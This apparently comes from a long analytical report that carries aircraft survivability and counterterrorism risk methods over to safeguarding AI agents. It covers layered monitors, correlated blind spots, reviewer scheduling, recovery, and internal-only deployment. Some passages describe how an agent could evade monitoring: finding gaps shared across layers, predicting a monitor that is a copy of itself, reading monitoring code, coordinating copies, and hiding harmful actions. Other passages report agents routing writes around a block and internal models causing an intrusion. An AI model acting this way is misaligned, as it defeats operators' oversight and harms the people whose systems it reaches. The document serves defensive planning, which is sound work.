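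Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This is less convincing than the committee's other arguments, because thousands of improbable scenarios can still amount to a large risk if the analyst adds them together. But it does show the danger of dismissing scenarios one at a time when the attacker will pick whichever works best.

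### When protection moves the attack

In an example with invented figures, an agent can cause the same loss by two routes, and in earlier tests it took route A 90% of the time. Its attempts succeed 60% of the time by route A and 40% by route B. The operator can spend the whole security budget on route A, which cuts that route's success rate to 10%, or split the budget, which cuts both routes' success rates to 30%.

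| Spending | Chance of success if the agent still takes A 90% of the time | Chance of success if the agent takes the better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 60% |
| All on route A | 13% | 40% |
| Split between A and B | 30% | 30% |

Splitting the budget is better than spending it all on route A if the agent adapts, even though the risk would be more than twice as high if the 90% were fixed. An operator who treats the 90% as fixed would spend everything on A and expect the risk to fall from 58% to 13%, but an agent that looks for the better route would move to B and succeed 40% of the time.

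The defender can also go wrong by ignoring what the attacker might find out. In an example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll from B to 100,000, or the toll from each to 200,000. If neither side can learn more, the attacker will choose B and the defender should protect against B alone. But suppose the attacker can discover beforehand whether B would work. If it would, the attacker uses it, and if not, the attacker falls back on A. Protecting only against B then leaves an expected toll of

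0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

while protecting against both leaves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000, or 144,000. An AI agent might do the equivalent research by checking whether a password works or by reading the code of a monitor.

Past success rates can also mislead a defender about which attacks to block. In another of their examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, but elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers most of type B. Each group does about twice as well with type B (91% against 50% for elite attackers, and 10% against 5% for ordinary ones). If the defender blocked type A and everyone switched to type B, with each group's type B success rate unchanged, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. A company whose logs mix attempts by strong and weak models could likewise block the wrong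 type of attack.

Barry Ezell, whose use of the formula Brown and Cox had criticized, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They also warned that an estimate can become wrong because an attacker reads it. If an attacker sees a ranking of five possible attacks and chooses the third, the ones at the top become the least likely. An agent with access to its operator's files might be able to read the operator's threat assessment.

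### What the agent doesn't know

Aircraft designers also face intelligent opponents, who develop new missiles to defeat existing countermeasures and place their batteries where they expect aircraft to fly. Survivability analysts deal with this partly by calculating the probability that a specified weapon will kill the aircraft. They also have more time to respond, because a new missile usually takes years to develop, whereas an agent can change its approach between one command and the next. The comparison with aircraft therefore supports using figures for a specified action, such as the chance that staff could restore the records if an agent deleted them, but gives much less support to averages over everything an agent might do.

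A better reply is that the agent can't line up the gaps in several layers without knowing where they are. It may not know which layers exist or how they work, and it may be unable to find out without setting off an alarm. In the hard-tenth example, suppose the agent can recognize one layer's hard actions but knows nothing about the other layer's.

| Overlap between the layers' hard actions | Joint miss rate if the agent knows nothing | If it knows one layer's hard actions | If it knows both layers' |
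|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.8% | 67% | 67% |
| By chance only | 1.0% | 8.2% | 67% |
| None | 0.36% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If the two layers' weaknesses overlap only by chance, an agent that knows one layer's weaknesses gets through 8.2% of the time, because the other layer stops nine in ten of the actions the agent picks. If they overlap completely, the agent does as well as if it knew both layers. Correlation therefore still matters against an intelligent agent, as long as the agent's knowledge is incomplete. Even an agent that knows everything gets through only 1.6% of the time if the layers have no hard actions in common. But because an agent may need only one shared hard action, showing that there are none is far more difficult than measuring a low average.

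Monitoring methods also tend not to stay secret. Researchers publish them, models may learn about them in training, and an agent working on a company's software may come across the monitoring code. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Keeping a monitor in reserve would also give agents no chance to learn how it works before it was used.

Layers that don't stop an action can still help by delaying the agent or revealing what it is doing. Suppose 20 actions would serve the agent's purpose, but only one gets past the layers and the agent can't tell which. If each blocked try has a 50% chance of getting the agent shut down, the agent finds the one that works before being shut down only about 10% of the time. The chance of shutdown depends on monitors that detect blocked tries and staff who act on them. The evaluation group METR assessed OpenAI's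 internal monitoring and reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps.

Layers may even deter an attempt. In the two-plan example, the attacker always tries something unless it can research both plans thoroughly. If it can, there is a 28% chance that it finds neither would work and does nothing. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders can sometimes reduce the threat by revealing how well prepared they are. For an AI operator, this conflicts with secrecy. Deterrence also has a drawback, because a deterred agent is still willing to do harm and looks the same as a harmless one. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 never attacked, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason.

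### Calculating the worst case

A defender who can't predict an attacker's choice can still work out how much damage the most harmful choice would do. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offered three ways to do this. A decision tree can replace each random terrorist choice with the most damaging branch. An optimization model can have the defender invest first, the attacker respond in the most damaging way, and the defender then limit the damage with whatever is in place. A game-theoretic model can find each side's best choice given what the other may do.

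Military analysts already had suitable tools. After 2001, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, where survivability was also a formal subject, took models of American forces attacking and made those forces the defender. They had produced more than a hundred such applications by 2008.

These models usually assume that the attacker wants to cause the losses the defender most wants to avoid. If the attacker wants something else, the losses will be no worse than predicted. But the worst case covers only attacks that analysts have put in the model. The committee therefore also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to win. Red teams can find attacks the analysts overlooked, though they don't show how to divide a budget among defences.

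Game theory can also help a defender who has too few inspectors. Suppose one reviewer can check an agent's activity in either the payment system or the customer database each day. In this invented example, a harmful action costs $10 million in payments or $4 million in the database if nobody checks, and nothing if the reviewer does. If the reviewer always checks payments, the agent attacks the database and costs the company $4 million. If the reviewer tosses a coin, the agent attacks payments, with an expected loss of $5 million. The best plan is to choose at random each day, with a five-in-seven chance of checking payments and a two-in-seven chance of checking the database. The expected loss is then about $2.9 million whichever system the agent attacks.

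The agent can know these odds without weakening the plan, as long as it can't tell where the reviewer is today. This eases the conflict between secrecy and deterrence, because the operator can announce that random checks take place and keep only each day's location secret.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker sees it before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard have used such games to schedule patrols. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using them to assign scarce reviewers to AI systems according to the risk of rare, severe failures instead of the average error. They mainly have human attackers in mind, such as people who corrupt training data, although the attacker in the game can also stand for worst-case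 failures. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and that it is unclear how to represent tasks in which several steps combine to cause harm.

Another approach is to design a safeguard that holds whatever the model does. *AgentCrypt* (2025) considers an AI agent that manages a private database. It models the agent as "semi-malicious", with an adversary in complete control of the randomness that selects the model's output. The proposed wrapper around the agent has to protect the data even then. An operator with this guarantee doesn't need to estimate how often the model misbehaves, but the guarantee covers only the harms included in its definition.

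Worst-case figures can be too pessimistic to be useful. In the ten-permission example, an agent that always picked the most dangerous permission would cause a loss 90% of the time, and an operator who planned only for that might never deploy an agent. Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) describes it as combining game theory with risk analysis, without the usual assumption that what each side knows is common knowledge.

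An operator could apply the idea to the two layers whose hard actions overlap by chance. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent knows nothing about the layers, a 25% chance that it knows one layer's hard actions and a 5% chance that it knows both layers'. The expected joint miss rate is

0.70 × 1.0% + 0.25 × 8.2% + 0.05 × 67% = 6.1%

More than half of this comes from the 5% chance that the agent knows everything. Operators can't measure that chance the way they can measure a miss rate, but the calculation shows that keeping the agent away from the monitoring code may be worth more than a small improvement in either layer.

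### One model at every step

In an air defence system, different people and machines find the aircraft, launch the missile and guide it, whereas an AI agent can plan every step itself. An agent that wants records gone has a reason to delete the backup too, unlike one that deletes them by accident. P_loss may therefore be far higher for deliberate deletions than for accidental ones, and an operator who measured it on accidents could underestimate it.

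METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses separately whether AI agents inside companies had the means, the motive and the opportunity to set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone knowing or approving. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three. These categories correspond only loosely to the steps of the chain, but they help an analyst focus on whether one agent could have everything it needed at the same time.

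Copies of a model create another shared cause of failure. A situation that leads one copy to attempt harm will probably lead others to attempt it too, and because the copies reason alike, they may choose the same moment without communicating. Copies can also search for gaps faster. If 20 copies each try a different one of the 20 actions at the same time, one is certain to get through. If they act one after another and staff shut them all down at the first alarm, the chance of success remains about 10% with the earlier alarm rate. An operator should therefore treat an alarm about one copy as an alarm about every copy.

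The danger is greater if the monitor is a copy of the agent. The agent can consider whether it would flag a planned action, and its answer may predict the monitor's verdict well. It could then learn which cases are hard for the monitor without reading any code or triggering an alarm. Models from different companies may also share enough habits for this to work to some extent. Giving the monitor a different prompt, or information the agent can't see, would make it harder to predict.

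A monitor might also let harmful actions through deliberately. Dung and Mai list collusion as a possible failure of several techniques in which one AI supervises another. They note that training with AI feedback has worked even when the models giving and receiving the feedback started as the same model, so developers may have little reason to start from different ones. In their example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Ten colluding copies could fail together more than 10% of the time, because each would let through actions it could have caught.

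The usual remedy is to make the layers as different as possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes layered safeguards against unlawful acts by AI systems. It treats collusion and models' preference for their own output as forms of correlated failure, so it divides the safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations. This makes collusion harder and prevents an agent from predicting every layer's response from its own, but an action may still get past them all.

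### Accidental and deliberate misconduct

Safety analysts ask how often a random event can occur. In slides for INCOSE, a systems engineering society, Gregory Wyss recommends different questions for malevolent acts: whether someone could cause the event, whether anyone would want to, and whether other targets would suit them better. An operator of AI agents needs to ask all of these questions.

An agent that deletes a folder because it misread an instruction hasn't chosen that folder for being poorly guarded. Averages over realistic tasks and joint miss rates from tests like Yang's are therefore informative about such accidents, but not about deliberate misconduct, where the agent may aim for the cases that contribute least to the average. To assess that risk, the operator needs the success rate of the most harmful action the agent could find and some idea of how much the agent knows.

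Averages become unreliable whenever an agent's choice of action depends on which actions the layers stop, even if the agent doesn't intend harm. In the run that Bouke described, an agent blocked on one channel got an unintended write through elsewhere. It may only have been trying to finish its task, but the safeguard still changed where the harm occurred.

An operator can check whether an agent adapts by blocking one route in staged tests and counting attempts on the others. If those attempts rise, the agent is adapting and the old averages no longer apply. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the agent isn't adapting, because an agent that suspects a test may hold back.

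## When is it better to limit exposure than to harden?

An AI operator with a limited budget can spend it on making harmful actions rarer or easier to survive. Aircraft designers face the same choice between helping an aircraft avoid hits and helping it withstand them. They compare candidate features in trade studies, weighing how much each adds to survivability against its cost, its weight and the performance it takes away.

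Bryant lists the usual ways to make an aircraft more survivable. Low signatures, jamming, decoys, attacks on enemy air defences, and better tactics and training help it avoid hits. Separating, duplicating, shielding or removing components, suppressing damage, and recovering lost functions help it withstand them. Most of these measures have drawbacks besides expense. Armour adds weight, for example, and a route that avoids missile batteries may also take the aircraft too far from its target.

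Some changes protect a vulnerable part and also make the aircraft harder to hit, with few drawbacks. Novak's A-20 had no armour for the pilot, and he thought adding some might be a worthwhile trade-off. But lowering the cockpit in the second version exposed less of the pilot without adding armour. Reshaping the fuselage behind it also reduced the frontal area and perhaps the radar reflection.

### Equal percentage cuts are worth the same

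Because P_K = P_H × P_K|H, cutting either factor by the same percentage reduces P_K equally, so money should go to whichever factor it can cut by the larger percentage. If P_H is 0.2 and P_K|H is 0.5 (invented figures), P_K is 0.10, and halving either factor lowers it to 0.05. Comparing cuts in percentage points is misleading, because taking ten points off P_H halves it and lowers P_K to 0.05, while taking ten points off P_K|H cuts it by only a fifth and lowers P_K to 0.08.

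The rule determines how to divide a budget but not how large the budget should be, and each feature reduces the value of the next. If a kill costs $1 million, a P_K of 0.10 means an expected loss of $100,000. A jammer that halves P_H for $40,000 saves $50,000, so it is worth buying. Shielding that halves P_K|H for the same price would also save $50,000 on its own. Once the aircraft has the jammer, though, the shielding saves only $25,000, which is less than it costs.

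Designers are reluctant to stop at that point when a crew's lives are at stake, so Born, Hall and Pedriani used an unmanned helicopter to demonstrate a full trade study in the JAS Program Office's *Aircraft Survivability* (2005). They simulated reconnaissance flights over a heavily defended area, counted the hits, and added up the cost of developing, buying, flying and replacing the aircraft. The costs were fictional, but the simulation shows how the simple rule can mislead.

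| Design | Infrared missiles fired | Infrared missile hits |
|---|---|---|
| Original (heat signature of 500 watts per steradian) | 17.1 | 4.3 |
| Signature cut to 50 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Signature cut to 5 | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Signature cut to 1 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Original signature, best countermeasure | 21.7 | 2.0 |

Cutting the heat signature by 99% did not reduce hits, because the missiles could still find the helicopter. Cutting it to 1 reduced hits by 60%, and that design cost the most to buy but the least over its lifetime. The design with a signature of 5 had the highest lifetime cost of the four, because the operator paid for the improvement and kept losing aircraft. An engineer testing small reductions one at a time would have given up before reaching the best design.

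The countermeasure that prevented the most losses, a directed-energy device, worked at a different step of the kill chain. It reduced the share of missiles that hit from 25% to 9%, although the enemy fired more of them, presumably because surviving aircraft stayed in range for longer. The savings from the prevented losses did not cover the device's higher price.

An AI operator can face the same kind of threshold. For example, cutting OpenClaw's command line off from the network left its risk score at the maximum. An operator should therefore compare complete sets of restrictions, not only the next one on the list.

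### Careless and deliberate hits

The rule also assumes that cutting one factor leaves the other unchanged. Suppose that half the hits in the first example are careless, with a 0.1 chance of a kill, and half are deliberate, with a 0.9 chance. P_K|H is still 0.5 on average and P_K is still 0.10. But the effect of halving P_H depends on which hits are removed. P_K falls only to 0.09 if they are all careless, but to 0.01 if they are all deliberate.

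| Change | P_H | P_K\|H | P_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Remove all the careless hits | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Remove half of each kind | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Remove all the deliberate hits | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Asking the agent to confirm each deletion might come close to the second row. An agent that has misread its instructions may notice the mistake, but one that wants the records gone will confirm. The number of harmful actions would halve, but the risk would fall by only a tenth, because the prevented actions would have caused only 10% of the losses.

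An operator who tracked only the average would also see P_K|H rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and might conclude that the backups had got worse, even though they had not changed.

Hardening can fail in the same way. A backup that the agent can also delete might halve the chance of a kill from careless hits but not from deliberate ones, which leaves P_K at 0.095. If a backup out of the agent's reach halves both chances, P_K falls to 0.05.

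Aircraft analysts have a similar problem when they weigh speed against visibility to sensors. The National Research Council warned that many other design and operational choices interact with both, so a study that varies only those two can give the wrong answer.

### Flying higher over Iraq

The 1991 air campaign against Iraq is a large-scale example of limiting exposure. Pilots had trained to attack from low altitude but abandoned the tactic early in the war, according to *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, a 1996 summary by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On the second day, Brigadier General Glosson ordered all coalition aircraft to attack from no lower than about 12,000 feet, above the reach of many Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

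The full evaluation, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), counted 31 aircraft lost or damaged in the first five days and 55 in the remaining 38 days, so the daily average fell from 6.2 to about 1.5. But the coalition also crippled Iraq's radar-guided missiles in those first days, and GAO concluded that nobody could separate the effect of altitude from that of those attacks.

GAO's breakdown of casualties by weapon allows a rough estimate of altitude's effect. Casualties from radar-guided missiles fell from 1.8 a day to 0.13, while those from other weapons, mainly guns and heat-seeking missiles, fell 70%, from 4.4 a day to 1.3. The coalition never effectively suppressed those other weapons, so altitude probably accounts for a good part of the 70% fall. It may not account for all of it, because 17 of the 31 early casualties came in the first 24 hours, when Iraqi defences were strongest and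 coalition pilots had the least combat experience.

The A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, provides further evidence. From 31 January its pilots were allowed to fly as low as 4,000 to 7,000 feet. GAO found altitudes for 32 of the US Air Force's aircraft casualties, and 21 of these occurred at or below 12,000 feet. Twelve of the 21 were A-10s, and ten of those came after the rule changed.

Flying higher made bombing less accurate. Unguided bombs drifted in the wind, and clouds, smoke and haze hid targets from the sensors that guided weapons needed. F-16 pilots told GAO they thought their unguided bombs were ineffective from high altitude against small targets such as tanks. The loss of accuracy was substantial because about 19 of every 20 munitions in the campaign were unguided.

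Lower accuracy can also cancel some of the safety gained by flying higher. If a strike from high altitude is half as likely to destroy its target, the air force has to fly twice as many strikes for the same result. Flying higher then reduces losses only if it cuts the risk per strike by more than half. The coalition could accept lower accuracy because it was very likely to win anyway. GAO quotes one general's view that no Iraqi target was important enough to justify a pilot's death. A commander whose army was about to lose might have chosen the lower altitude.

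The campaign also shows how easily an expensive safeguard can be credited with protection that a cheap one provided. The F-117 stealth aircraft suffered no losses or damage in 1,788 strikes, but it flew only at night and at medium altitude. At the overall rate of 1.7 casualties per 1,000 strikes, ordinary aircraft flying the same number of strikes would be expected to have about three casualties, with only a 5% chance of none, so GAO was wrong to calculate that they would most likely have had none. GAO's better evidence is that A-10s and F-16s each flew at least as many night strikes as the F-117 with no recorded night casualties, although nobody recorded the time of day for 25 of the war's 86 casualties.

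GAO's conclusions about stealth remain in dispute. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the 1996 summary as terrible military advice. But anyone who adds a monitor and removes the agent's network access in the same week has the same difficulty telling which change worked.

### Tougher helicopters

Helicopters often have to fly low to do their job, so hardening matters more for them. *Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability* (Couch and Lindell, 2010) reports the unclassified results of a Pentagon study that Congress ordered. American forces lost 2,066 helicopters to enemy action in Vietnam, or 16.26 per 100,000 flight hours. In Afghanistan and Iraq, from October 2001 to September 2009, they lost 70, or 2.31 per 100,000 flight hours, about one-seventh the Vietnam rate.

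After Vietnam, the Army required its new utility helicopter, which became the UH-60 Black Hawk, to fly safely for at least 30 minutes after a rifle-calibre armour-piercing bullet hit it anywhere. The Black Hawk and the AH-64 Apache, which had to meet stricter requirements, flew 60% of the combat hours in Afghanistan and Iraq. Small arms and automatic weapons caused 94% of combat losses in Vietnam but only 31% in those two wars, even though they still hit helicopters more often than any other weapon did.

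Combining these figures shows that the improvement was limited to small arms and automatic weapons. Losses to them fell from about 15.3 to 0.7 per 100,000 hours, a 21-fold drop, while losses to all other weapons rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. Hardening against bullets did much less against rockets and guided missiles, which became the main threat. The remaining losses were also deadlier, averaging 2.07 deaths each compared with 1.48 in Vietnam, so the death rate per flight hour fell only fivefold while the loss rate fell sevenfold.

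Hardening and night flying both contributed to the 21-fold drop. Crews in the later wars had night-vision equipment and routinely flew in the dark, when gunners could not easily see them. Three-quarters of the combat losses still happened in daylight or twilight. To work out how much of the drop came from tougher aircraft and how much from fewer hits, we would need the number of hits per flight hour in each war.

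Night flying may also have increased the risk of accidents. Accidents in the combat zones destroyed or badly damaged more than twice as many helicopters as the enemy did (157 compared with 70). About 60% of those accidents happened at night, compared with 38% of accidents elsewhere. Crews in the combat zones flew a larger share of their hours at night and accepted more risk, so the comparison doesn't show how much more dangerous darkness was. But a measure that avoids one danger can increase another, and a study that counts only losses to enemy action would miss the increase.

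Couch and Lindell also report that combat jets in Desert Storm had a significantly lower loss rate than in Vietnam only during the first three days. Once the jets flew more missions in close support of ground troops, their loss rate was the same as in Vietnam. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that losses were historically low, though the two studies may have counted different things. For helicopters, Couch and Lindell conclude that technology that limits exposure is valuable, but that missions requiring low flight will still need aircraft that can survive being hit.

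### The choices for an AI operator

The same choices are available for an agent's surroundings, but the boundary between limiting exposure and hardening is in a slightly different place. Aircraft engineers count removing a component as a way to withstand hits, whereas removing an agent's permission limits exposure because it lowers P_reach in the four-step chain.

| Choice | What it lowers | Main cost |
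|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | P_reach | The agent can't finish tasks that need them |
| Narrower deployment | Number of tasks, and P_attempt if the riskiest ones go | The operator gives up some uses |
| Internal-only use | Exposure of and to outside users | Outsiders lose the benefits |
| Backups under separate control | P_loss | Storage and administration |
| Reversible actions, such as deletions that take effect after 30 days | P_loss | Delay, and data that stays around for longer |
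| Separated systems | P_loss, by stopping damage from spreading | Slower work across systems |
| Fast recovery | P_loss | Drills and staff on call |

The measures in the first three rows usually reduce the agent's usefulness, while those in the last four mostly take money and time, so the two groups are hard to compare unless the operator puts a dollar value on the work. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year worth $1 each and causes three losses a year at $100,000 each. Removing one permission would halve the losses but also stop a fifth of the work, saving $150,000 a year but losing $200,000 of work. A backup system that halved P_loss would save the same $150,000 and cost $60,000 a year, so the operator should buy the backup and keep the permission.

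If each loss cost $1 million instead, the backup would save $1.5 million. Removing the permission as well would save another $750,000 for the same $200,000 of work, so the operator should do both.

Some operators may prefer to count losses per completed task, much as an air force might count aircraft lost per target destroyed. If a restriction cuts losses by 40% and completed tasks by 30%, losses per completed task fall by only 14%. If staff do the remaining work by hand, their mistakes belong in the comparison too.

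An agent's job often narrows the choice. An agent that replaces old passwords needs permission to revoke them, just as a helicopter that supports troops needs to fly low. The operator therefore has to concentrate on making a wrong revocation easy to reverse. An agent that summarizes documents doesn't need permission to send them outside the company. Limiting exposure is better in that case because it barely affects the agent's work, and no backup would undo a disclosure.

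Restrictions are also easiest to impose before anyone depends on the access. Bryant makes this point about aircraft, where designers can save a great deal of money by removing components early. Taking a permission away from an agent after a year may break many processes that other people have built around it.

### Designing for recovery

Software offers far more opportunity for recovery than aircraft do. Barnett divides survivability into prevention before an attack, mitigation during it and recovery afterwards. An aircraft's systems have to mitigate an attack within the time a fight allows, while repairs to the fleet can take as long as operations permit. Bryant includes some recovery during the flight. The aircraft could reload clean software, return to an earlier version or switch to a basic one that does only enough to get home. The memory for this is fairly cheap, but the stored copy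 must be hard for attackers to overwrite.

A company running an AI agent could keep regular copies of its systems and a simple script that carries out the essential work while staff investigate. How much this helps depends on how quickly staff notice and undo the harm. Suppose they have four hours to undo a harmful action before it becomes an unacceptable loss. If they notice it early enough in 80% of cases and restore the data in 90% of those, they prevent the loss 72% of the time and P_loss is 28%. Perfect restoration would lower P_loss to 20%. Raising the chance of noticing in time to 95% instead would lower it to 14.5%, so in this example better detection would reduce the risk more than better backups.

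Harm could be much harder to detect if the agent hid its actions. If staff noticed only 30% of deliberate harm in time, P_loss for those actions would be 73% with the same backups. The operator would then want ways to recover that depend less on quick detection, such as long delays before deletions take effect or copies kept for months.

Recovery measures also help with ordinary mistakes, a benefit that a trade study considering only a hostile agent would miss. Barnett recommends that, where possible, mitigation and recovery measures work regardless of the cause. The helicopter study supports this. Weapons directly killed only 12 of the 145 people who died in combat losses, and the crash most likely killed the other 133. Better seats and restraints would therefore protect people in crashes caused by missile strikes or accidents, and accidents made up 81% of all 375 helicopter losses. Similarly,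 backups may save a company enough after disk failures and employee mistakes to cover their cost before any agent turns against it.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Short of not training a model, the most drastic way for an AI developer to limit exposure is not to release it. Whether to release the strongest models was in dispute in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. Its more than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

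People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some saw a middle course in which the companies would keep the models internal but give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company believes its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models.

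Anthropic's point follows from the careless and deliberate example if we replace the two kinds of hit with outside and inside use. Suppose a model performs 900,000 tasks for outside customers and 100,000 inside the company, and takes a harmful action in one task per 100,000 in both settings. A customer's systems give the model little power, so each harmful action has a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster. Inside the company, where the model works on training infrastructure and security controls, the chance is 5%.

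| Deployment | Harmful actions | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Outside and inside | 10 | 0.059 |
| Inside only | 1 | 0.050 |
| Inside only, with twice as much internal use | 2 | 0.100 |

Withholding the model prevents 90% of the harmful actions but only 15% of the expected disasters. If the company then used the spare computing capacity to double its internal use, the risk would be higher than before. All these figures are invented, and they describe a model that causes harm on its own. If the main danger were outsiders using the model to build weapons, withholding it would remove most of the risk.

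An internal model can still harm outsiders. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that decides not to release a model should therefore also restrict what it can do internally and harden the systems it can reach. Otherwise the company gives up much of the model's usefulness to the public without addressing the most dangerous part of its exposure.

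### A different layer or a better one?

An operator who decides to lower P_pass can either improve an existing layer or add one that fails differently. Improving a layer multiplies the share of harmful actions that get through by the fraction of its misses that remain after the improvement. Adding a layer multiplies that share by the new layer's miss rate on *the actions that the other layers let through*. If both options take the same resources, the operator should choose the one with the smaller multiplier.

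In the hard-tenth example, halving the first layer's misses would cut the share that gets through to 5%. That is better than adding a second layer of the same kind (6.8%) but worse than adding the cruder, independent one (3%). Yang's hand-written rules were nearly such a layer for the kind of actions they were written for. Dung and Mai prefer pairing alignment techniques that share few failure modes for the same reason.

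The case for adding a different layer is even stronger if the agent looks for gaps, because an existing layer may keep the same kind of blind spot after it is improved. The case is weaker if the existing layer has an obvious flaw that staff could fix in a day.

Bryant thinks redundant aircraft systems should ideally have different hardware and software, but considers this prohibitively expensive in most cases. A cheaper option is to keep an older or stripped-down version of the software on the same computer. This would help against an attack that depends on a recent change, but not against a flaw that both versions share. Several versions can also run as virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one physical computer, but an attacker who takes over the program that manages them controls them all.

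Layers that miss different harmful actions may also raise false alarms about different harmless ones. Suppose an agent proposes a million harmless actions a year and each of two layers wrongly blocks 2% of them. Staff would have to handle 20,000 false alarms if the layers made exactly the same mistakes, and 39,600 if their mistakes were independent. At five minutes each, the extra 19,600 would take more than 1,600 hours, or most of one person's working year. The operator also has to retest the layers together whenever either layer's provider changes its model.

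These drawbacks are a reason to consider recovery before adding another monitor. A separate backup fails for different reasons from a monitor, raises no false alarms and doesn't depend on recognizing a harmful action before it happens. But somebody still has to notice the damage while the backup is good.
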